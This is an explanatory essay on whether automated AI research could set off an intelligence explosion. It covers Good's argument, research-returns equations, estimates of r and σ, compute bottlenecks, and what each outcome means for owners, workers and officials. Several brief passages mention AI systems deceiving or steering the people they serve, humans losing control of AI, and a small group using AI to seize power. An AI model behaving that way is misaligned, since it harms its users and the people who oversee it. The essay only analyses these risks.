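# Whether AI could grow explosively powerful within a few years, and what that would mean for the wealthy and for everyone else

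## What the question asks and the terms it needs

If machines came to outthink people within a few years, would a fortune protect its owner any better than a job protects a worker? The question arises from an old idea about artificial intelligence (AI). A machine that can do AI research could help build a better machine, which could help build a still better one, and progress might run far ahead of anything people have had to adjust to. Nobody has yet observed such runaway progress. But the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development (R&D), and AI systems already write most of the code inside those companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose twenty-two authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI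 and Anthropic, urges governments to prepare for the possibility now.

A job protects a worker because somebody needs the work. A hospital that underpays a good nurse may lose her, and a government that neglects its workers risks strikes and lower tax revenue. Wealth protects its owner because courts enforce claims to shares, land and bank deposits, and other people honour them. If a machine can do the nurse's work for less money, she loses her protection, while a shareholder still owns the shares. That is the simplest reason to expect the rich to remain secure. The reason for doubt is that much of what money buys today (lawyers, guards, managers, political influence) is other people's work, and that states respect property partly because owners and their employees keep the economy running. It is an open question whether courts and other people would still honour owners' claims once nobody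 needed the owners' work or judgement.

### Good's argument

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

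Good had already described the social consequences in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He expected that once a machine was good enough to design its own successor, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would then need to work. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the later paper he also estimated what the machine would be worth. Another writer had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million. Good suggested a million times as much for the machine, a "megakeynes", but added that the value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant. His estimate was for the world as a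 whole, and people now disagree about who would receive that value.

Good's premises don't guarantee his conclusion. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20. An explosion requires the gains to stay large or the rounds to get shorter, and whether either would happen is an empirical question.

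Later writers therefore attach conditions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, holds that the feedback might produce an explosion under certain conditions, but that in other cases the gains could quickly fizzle out. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers disagree about whether one is possible at all. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is bluntly sceptical, pointing out that sixty years of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars have produced no machine that improves itself openly and indefinitely without human help. That record shows that Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, and it is evidence against treating an explosion as settled. It is weaker evidence against the conditional claim, because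 for nearly all of those sixty years no machine could do a researcher's work, and Good's argument is about what follows once one can.

### Terms for the pace of AI

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In some mathematical models, capability rises to infinity by a definite date, which is called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen.

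Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. It may be slow or fast, and a faster take-off leaves people less time to respond. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow take-off in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after the machines reach the human average. During those years, people could test the systems repeatedly and build institutions around them.

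The mechanism behind a fast take-off would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. A workshop does something similar when it uses its lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe, then uses that one to make another that is more accurate still. Making better chair legs every year wouldn't count, because better chair legs don't help anyone make lathes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the improvement has to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

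The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is a little misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, even if no single program rewrites its own code. The same paper warns that a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself show that the loop has closed. AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies, which is evidence of heavy assistance but does not show whether each round of progress makes the next one larger or quicker. Ord uses the term very broadly, for everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which they do none. On his usage, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, and an intelligence explosion is only one of its possible results.

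### Terms for the economy and for control

Full automation means that machines can do every task people now do for pay, at equal or lower cost. In a bakery, this would include kneading, deliveries, accounts, hiring and deciding whether to open a second shop. Cost matters as much as ability, because a robot that mends the bakery's pipes at ten times a plumber's price would not replace the plumber. Automating AI research, where an intelligence explosion would start, is much narrower than full automation and could happen well before it.

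The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. Suppose a bakery has $300,000 a year left after paying for flour and electricity, and spends $200,000 of it on wages while the other $100,000 goes to the owner of the building and the ovens. The labour share is two thirds and the capital share is one third. National figures add up these amounts across the economy. If machines took over all the jobs in the bakery, the whole $300,000 would go to the owners of the machines and the premises.

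The labour share is a proportion of income, so it can fall even while workers' pay rises. If the bakery's income grew tenfold, to $3 million, and the labour share fell to one fifth, the staff would receive $600,000, three times what they had before. A collapse in the labour share therefore would not necessarily make workers poor, though their income could still grow more slowly than the owners' even if AI brought great abundance.

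Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what it is meant to do. If an owner tells a bookkeeping program to reduce her tax bill and it hides her income from the tax office, it has followed her instruction but not done what she meant. A definition of alignment also has to specify whose intentions count. A shopping assistant that steers customers to the most expensive brand may be perfectly aligned with the shop but badly aligned with the customer. Good wanted a machine that would tell "us" how to control it, and machines with the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say what should happen when human beings want incompatible things.

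### Which wealthy people, and what they might lose

"The wealthy" covers at least three kinds of elite. Owners, such as an heiress with shares and office buildings, hold assets. Controllers direct the leading AI systems by deciding what the systems learn to do, who may use them and whose instructions take priority. The head of an AI company is a controller, and a few engineers with the right access might be too. Officials, such as presidents, generals and judges, command the state. The roles overlap. A founder who runs an AI company and holds a large stake in it is both an owner and a controller, and a president who took over the company's systems would become a controller too.

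The distinction matters because the three depend on one another. Owners need officials to enforce their titles. Officials need soldiers, clerks and police who will carry out orders, although Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people who must cooperate for someone to seize power. Controllers need systems that are aligned with them in particular, because they have no control over a system that doesn't follow their orders. An heiress, a laboratory head and a general who are all rich today may therefore have quite different prospects.

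Any of them could also be subordinated in several ways. The mildest is losing relative wealth. A family whose income doubles while other fortunes grow a hundredfold can buy more than before, but will still be outbid for a house by the sea.

A second kind of loss is disempowerment, which means losing the ability to affect what happens. People can be disempowered without losing any income. A rich child whose trustee makes every decision lives in comfort but has no say, and a whole population could be in the same position if machines, or the few people who direct them, made the decisions.

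The question also concerns physical safety. In 1959 Good had already considered the possibility of extermination, and Chan and colleagues list human extinction among the extreme outcomes of losing control over AI systems. Money has helped people escape many dangers, but mostly dangers that affected some places and not others.

Alan Turing described a loss of pride, which is none of these. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 remark that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, they ought as a species to feel greatly humbled. In that example people still control the machines, whereas the disputes over wealth and power are about people who have lost that control or find that somebody else has it.

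### Four views of the outcome, and a dispute about speed

One view is that owners gain and workers lose, because income moves from wages to assets while the law continues to protect property. The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* takes the bleaker view that the wealthy lose too, since neither the state nor the machines would depend on them any longer. Other writers expect the small group directing the strongest systems to take control, regardless of who owns the shares. The hopeful view is that most people gain, because cures and cheap goods would spread far beyond the machines' owners.

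These views overlap more than their labels suggest. Most people could gain income but lose all influence, and a small group could take control and then be generous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI might give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, and also that whoever controls the most capable systems might take over.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI could advance, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the dispute. Some expect automated research to accelerate itself, while others expect the need to test ideas on scarce computing hardware to hold it back. Speed matters to all four views because it determines how long governments have to change laws and taxes, and how long rival powers have to respond.

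*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conveys the difficulty by asking readers to imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up with the technology, so the paper also describes a century of change that takes the normal hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

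The same arithmetic applies to taxes. If a legislature takes three years to design and pass a tax on AI profits, AI will have had three years to progress in the meantime. If progress ran at ten times the present pace, that would amount to thirty years' worth, and the firms or people the legislature meant to tax might have moved, merged or become too powerful to tax. This delay affects whether workers share in the owners' gains. The owners would also have just as little time to secure legal protection against a state that no longer needed them.

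Faster progress would widen the leader's advantage over its rivals. A company or country three months behind the leader today would, if progress were ten times faster, be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest, though Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology to followers could help preserve checks on power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that agreements to share power are feasible only if people reach them before the explosion, because afterwards the strong would have little reason to sign.

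*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's harsher conclusion that if an AI can grow on a timescale that seems fast to people, plans that rely on people noticing and restraining it will probably fail in the long run. That follows only for the fastest cases. If take-off lasted fifty years, societies could react to trouble as it appeared, as they have with most technologies. But a slow take-off could still end in full automation. The nurse and the shareholder would then face the same question about what protects them, though they would have had more time to prepare.

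Good feared that there would be hardly any transition. In his 1959 lecture, he supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Events have gone better than he expected on this point. AI systems already do useful research work, and Chan and colleagues estimate that the resulting productivity gains are still below the level that would set off an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

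## The case that AI progress could become explosive

The argument that AI progress could become explosive took its present form in 2025, when Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They argued that once AI systems did all the work of AI research, better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Both later co-wrote a September 2026 paper with Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in what people believe about the technology's power.

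As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

### More researchers, then better machines

Chan and colleagues think AI systems could fully automate AI research before they automate most other work. The job is mostly digital and often has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a program runs. AI companies also have a strong reason to automate it before their competitors do, and they have more data on how they work than anyone else has. Chan and colleagues note that some tentative extrapolations have AI systems completing months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

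The company could then run as many automated researchers as its computers could support. Chan and colleagues estimate that number from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

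The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that OpenAI could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though for now only on a narrow set of tasks, and called their calculation speculative. The estimate of 20 million also depends on the cost of running an expert-level system, which Chan and colleagues assume to be about the same as for today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the number would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ now.

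To judge how much difference so many extra researchers would make, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse. If the companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This suggests that a larger workforce would help, but it doesn't settle how much. Adding ninety cooks to a restaurant kitchen that has ten might only crowd it, even though the kitchen couldn't serve dinner with just one.

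In the second part of the mechanism, the automated researchers improve the software they run on. If they halve the computing power needed for the same work, the company can run twice as many of them on the machines it already owns. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026). At that rate, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as many automated researchers in less than two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, however.

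*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency gains of about tenfold a year and hardware growth of about 2.5-fold a year would together increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI systems do only a small part of the world's research, but once they do half of it, the total grows at close to their rate.

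Older technologies have had feedback loops too. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. But engineers still had to do much of the design, so a faster chip sped up only some of the work on its successor. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because, as AI systems take over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

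### Why software is the fast route

Software here includes the data, algorithms and code behind an AI system and the way a laboratory organises its research. Hardware means the quality and quantity of the computers. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates designing better chips from building the factories that make them. A software intelligence explosion would need only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion would also need better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion would need AI to improve chip production as well.

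The routes differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. A company can put a better AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. A better chip has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought therefore expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last.

The hardware route to an explosion is slow, even though the amount of hardware is growing quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But companies can buy more chips whether or not AI systems helped to design them. For hardware to drive an explosion, AI systems would themselves have to help produce better or more plentiful chips, and each round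 of that would take a long time.

Forethought argues that even if AI-driven improvements in software could not produce an explosion alone, they could do so together with slower AI-driven improvements in chip technology. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which automation of both software and hardware research, if it advanced fast enough, could in principle trigger an explosion even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

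Whether the explosion came from new chips or better software would also affect who had bargaining power. A company that needed new chips would depend on the owners of factories, land and power stations, and would have to pay them. A software explosion could run on computers the company already had, so the people controlling its systems might need little from other owners while it lasted. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that companies might focus on automating their own research before applying AI across the economy. AI progress could then accelerate before most of the world, including many shareholders, knew about it.

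### The race between more researchers and harder ideas

More researchers speed up progress, but ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. To see which effect wins, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation, which Ord traces to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

progress = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software. If a new training method needs half the computing power to produce an equally good system, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. L is the amount of research labour, and progress is how much A rises in, say, a month.

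The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding among researchers. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β were 0, a fixed team could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, but when β is above 0, that percentage shrinks. At 0.4, it falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

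A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

Automated research changes the equation because L no longer has to be a number of people. If AI systems do all the work on a fixed stock of computers, twice the efficiency means twice as many automated researchers. L is then proportional to A, and putting A in its place gives:

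progress = constant × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is a constant times A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If β is larger, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. Progress accelerates only when r is above 1, a condition that Good's argument left out. Ho and Whitfill describe r by what happens to efficiency when research input doubles. If efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

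Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for the returns to research effort. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5, but Ord's r is 1.2. Both measures cross 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but a reader who compares their values directly will misjudge how strong the feedback is.

### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, and AI systems have just taken over all AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, which means that efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. Assume that the first doubling also takes 7.6 months.

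When efficiency doubles, so does the number of automated researchers. Allowing for crowding among them, that makes progress about 1.52 times as fast. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by about 0.76. Together, these effects make growth 1.15 times as fast, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 6.6 months, the third takes 5.7, and the eleventh takes 1.9.

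If the first doubling took 7.6 months and each later one took 13% less time than the one before, all the doublings together would take 7.6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 58 months. Growth would reach a vertical asymptote, with an unlimited number of doublings in less than five years. Ord compares such models to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though some limit later flattens the curve. Even a short accelerating phase could cover an enormous range of capabilities.

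If the values are swapped, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the returns to research effort fall to 0.67, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.7 months and the eleventh about 30. AI systems still do all the research and improve themselves, but each improvement has a weaker effect on the pace than the last.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ−β and on how fast efficiency is growing at the start. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, for example, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.986 times as long as the last, and people would hardly notice the acceleration.

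### What the estimates of r show

To estimate r from history, researchers need to know how much effort went into improving AI software and how much the software improved. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast software in each subfield had improved. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

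All three estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above 1. The ranges for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models often use a design feature inspired by work on computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. Their measure of results is also crude. They had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume that progress was constant, which could hide a recent acceleration.

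They also estimated r without relying on papers, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded annual rates, computing power grew at about 1.3 and staff at about 0.85. Research input therefore grew at about 1.15 if computing power gets two thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of research spending. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI and probably grew more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

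Chan and colleagues identify further errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when computing power is abundant. The estimates may therefore credit software with improvements that wouldn't have happened on a fixed stock of computers, which would make r look too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and counting them could raise r.

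The equation works as written if A measures how cheaply a company can run a given system, because doubling A then doubles the number of automated researchers. But the estimates mostly use the cost of training, and cheaper training produces smarter systems rather than more of them. To use the same equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that smarter systems add to the research workforce in direct proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

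Ord says that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows, and leave out intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also choose to make its systems smarter whenever that helped more. One brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones can. Ho and Whitfill are less sure how including intelligence would change the results. They agree that it may be extremely valuable in research, and remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. But they note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the measures of efficiency in the models, which would lower r.

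### From the estimates to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates in the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (The returns to research effort are then 1.39. Ord's r happens to have the same value because β is almost exactly 1.) The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They use an estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling.

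Efficiency has to double about eight and a half times for progress to become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues round up to nine and add the shrinking intervals between doublings, which total about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI systems have taken over all AI research, so the projection doesn't include a date for the start of an explosion.

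The worked example has a higher r, at 1.5, yet takes about 53 months to reach the same tenfold pace. Its slower start and its smaller difference between λ and β each account for roughly half of the gap in proportional terms. The same formula gives these times for a tenfold acceleration:

| Difference between λ and β | First doubling takes 7.6 months | First doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---:|---:|
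| 0.20 | 53 months | 31 months |
| 0.39 | 29 months | 17 months |

The difference between λ and β also determines how much more efficient software must become for progress to speed up by a given amount. With Chan and colleagues' figures, progress is ten times as fast once efficiency has risen about 370-fold. In the worked example, the same speedup requires a 100,000-fold rise. Computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, and nobody knows how far away they are. Progress is more likely to reach those limits before the tenfold speedup if it needs the larger rise in efficiency.

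The projection's large difference between λ and β rests on a value of λ that is hard to believe. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive as others joined. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say that they can't estimate λ and β separately from the data, and hope that the ratio is still about right. That may be enough to support the conclusion that progress accelerates, but not the timetable, which depends on the difference. If the ratio, r, stays at 1.39 and λ falls to 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months, or about 37 if λ is 0.6.

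The starting pace is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold improvement for matching GPT-2, which is a doubling about every nine months. With that starting pace and Chan and colleagues' other figures, progress would reach a tenfold pace after nearly three years, twice as long as with the 4.5-month estimate. The nine-month figure may understate recent progress because it covers seven years and one modest level of performance.

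The projection may be too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's rate of progress and lets the rate climb from there, without an immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join the work. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), treat that jump as a separate quantity. They also include how far software can improve before it reaches its limits and the diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel, both of which would hold progress back.

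The equation is least reliable when progress is fastest. For any values of λ and β that make progress accelerate, a tenfold pace arrives when nine tenths of the time to the vertical asymptote has passed. In Chan and colleagues' case, the asymptote comes at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold point. Economists developed the equation for research that grows by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The tenfold figure is therefore better as evidence that a large acceleration is possible than as a forecast of its date.

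The difference between 17 months and four years matters to the heiress and the nurse because a legislature that needs three years to pass a tax could finish in time only on the slower timetable. Even that timetable assumes that automated researchers can keep making progress without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one standard way of accounting for this constraint would divide every estimate of r by three, lowering the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

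## Why the feedback loop might stay weak, and what measurements show

Dividing r by three would make the projected explosion fizzle out. That division depends on an assumption about how research effort and compute combine. AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas and compute to test them. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow enormously while the amount of compute stayed about the same. Progress would keep speeding up only if extra thought could make up for a shortage of experiments.

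### Whether thought can replace experiments

A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver, but a chemist short of test tubes can still get further by thinking harder about which tests to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

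In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what σ between compute and research labour means for an explosion on fixed hardware. In terms of r, their conditions are:

| σ between compute and research labour | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

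The middle row shows r divided by three, which assumes that compute has two thirds of the weight and labour one third. That split is uncertain. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which puts labour's weight at 41%. Estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 would then shrink to between 0.5 and 0.8, still too low for an explosion. An explosion would require r to be above about 2.4 before this adjustment, which is within the uncertainty range for language models but well above the central estimates.

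An explosion is very unlikely in the last row's case, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies responded to prices. A company that shifts heavily towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff is treating the two as substitutes. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of AI chips. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

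In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. On this estimate, millions of automated researchers could make up for a fixed stock of computers.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest training runs, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

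The same history can suggest either that computation substitutes for researchers' time or that it doesn't, depending on which computation counts. Over the decade, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' time, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If all computation is useful for research, this suggests that companies were substituting it for researchers' time as it became cheaper. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If only those experiments count, companies were spending a growing share on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

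More efficient software doesn't remove this constraint. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the company train a more ambitious model on its existing machines, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Better extrapolation could help, because a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them in place of one. A one-off gain would not change whether progress becomes explosive, but automated researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could loosen the limit repeatedly. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in ever larger systems.

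Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had data on training compute but not on research compute, so they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but assuming that it did also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is meant to study.

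The baseline estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which is below the threshold, though only by about one standard error. The second version gives values close to zero or below in every check. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because that version controls for training compute, and the figures for research compute are training compute divided by three.

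Even if compute and labour are complements, an explosion could begin before a shortage of compute stopped it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's statement of the objection, that a software-driven acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Epoch AI adds that nobody has a good estimate of how soon that would happen, but that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. Whitfill raises the related possibility that σ starts above 1 and falls as automated labour becomes abundant, so that progress takes off for a while and then fizzles. The compute objection may therefore be more about how far an explosion could go than about whether one could start.

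Training, as well as testing, needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme case, each improvement would help only if the company had enough training compute to use it. Capability on fixed hardware would then stop rising, however good the automated researchers were. But companies may have found methods that suit large scales because they were planning ever larger training runs. If so, researchers limited to fixed hardware might find methods that suit it.

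If compute does set the limit, people who control chips, electricity and land keep some power over the pace of AI progress, and so do people who live near proposed data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Tasks that people still have to do

If AI systems did nine tenths of AI research at enormous speed, people would still have to do the remaining tenth, and everything else might have to wait for them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this problem by treating research as many tasks that complement one another. AI can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which is efficiency.

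Efficiency and capability need to improve together. If only efficiency rises, automated work has to wait for the tasks that people still do. Raising capability alone makes the company spread the same computers over more tasks, with less machine labour for each.

In the model, the share of tasks that still needs humans also limits research output. Tadepalli's value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is 0.61. At that value, a laboratory whose AI systems could do half the tasks would produce at most about six times what its people could produce alone, even with unlimited machine labour. If the systems could do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Because the limit rises so steeply as the human share shrinks, an explosion can happen in this model even if AI never does every task, as long as that share keeps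 shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability and efficiency from recent AI progress. As with r, both have to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth.

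The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49% figure is not an overall forecast. It is better read as an answer to the narrower question of whether machine labour could take over from human labour quickly enough if that compute were not a problem. On that question, tasks that resist automation look like a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. The capability estimate is the less direct of the two, however, because Tadepalli derives it from the length of the software and research tasks that AI systems can complete, and has to assume how many longer tasks research contains.

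Cunningham and colleagues describe another way incomplete automation could stop an acceleration. AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, especially where results are easy to check. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The result would be a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends once AI has used up the easy gains.

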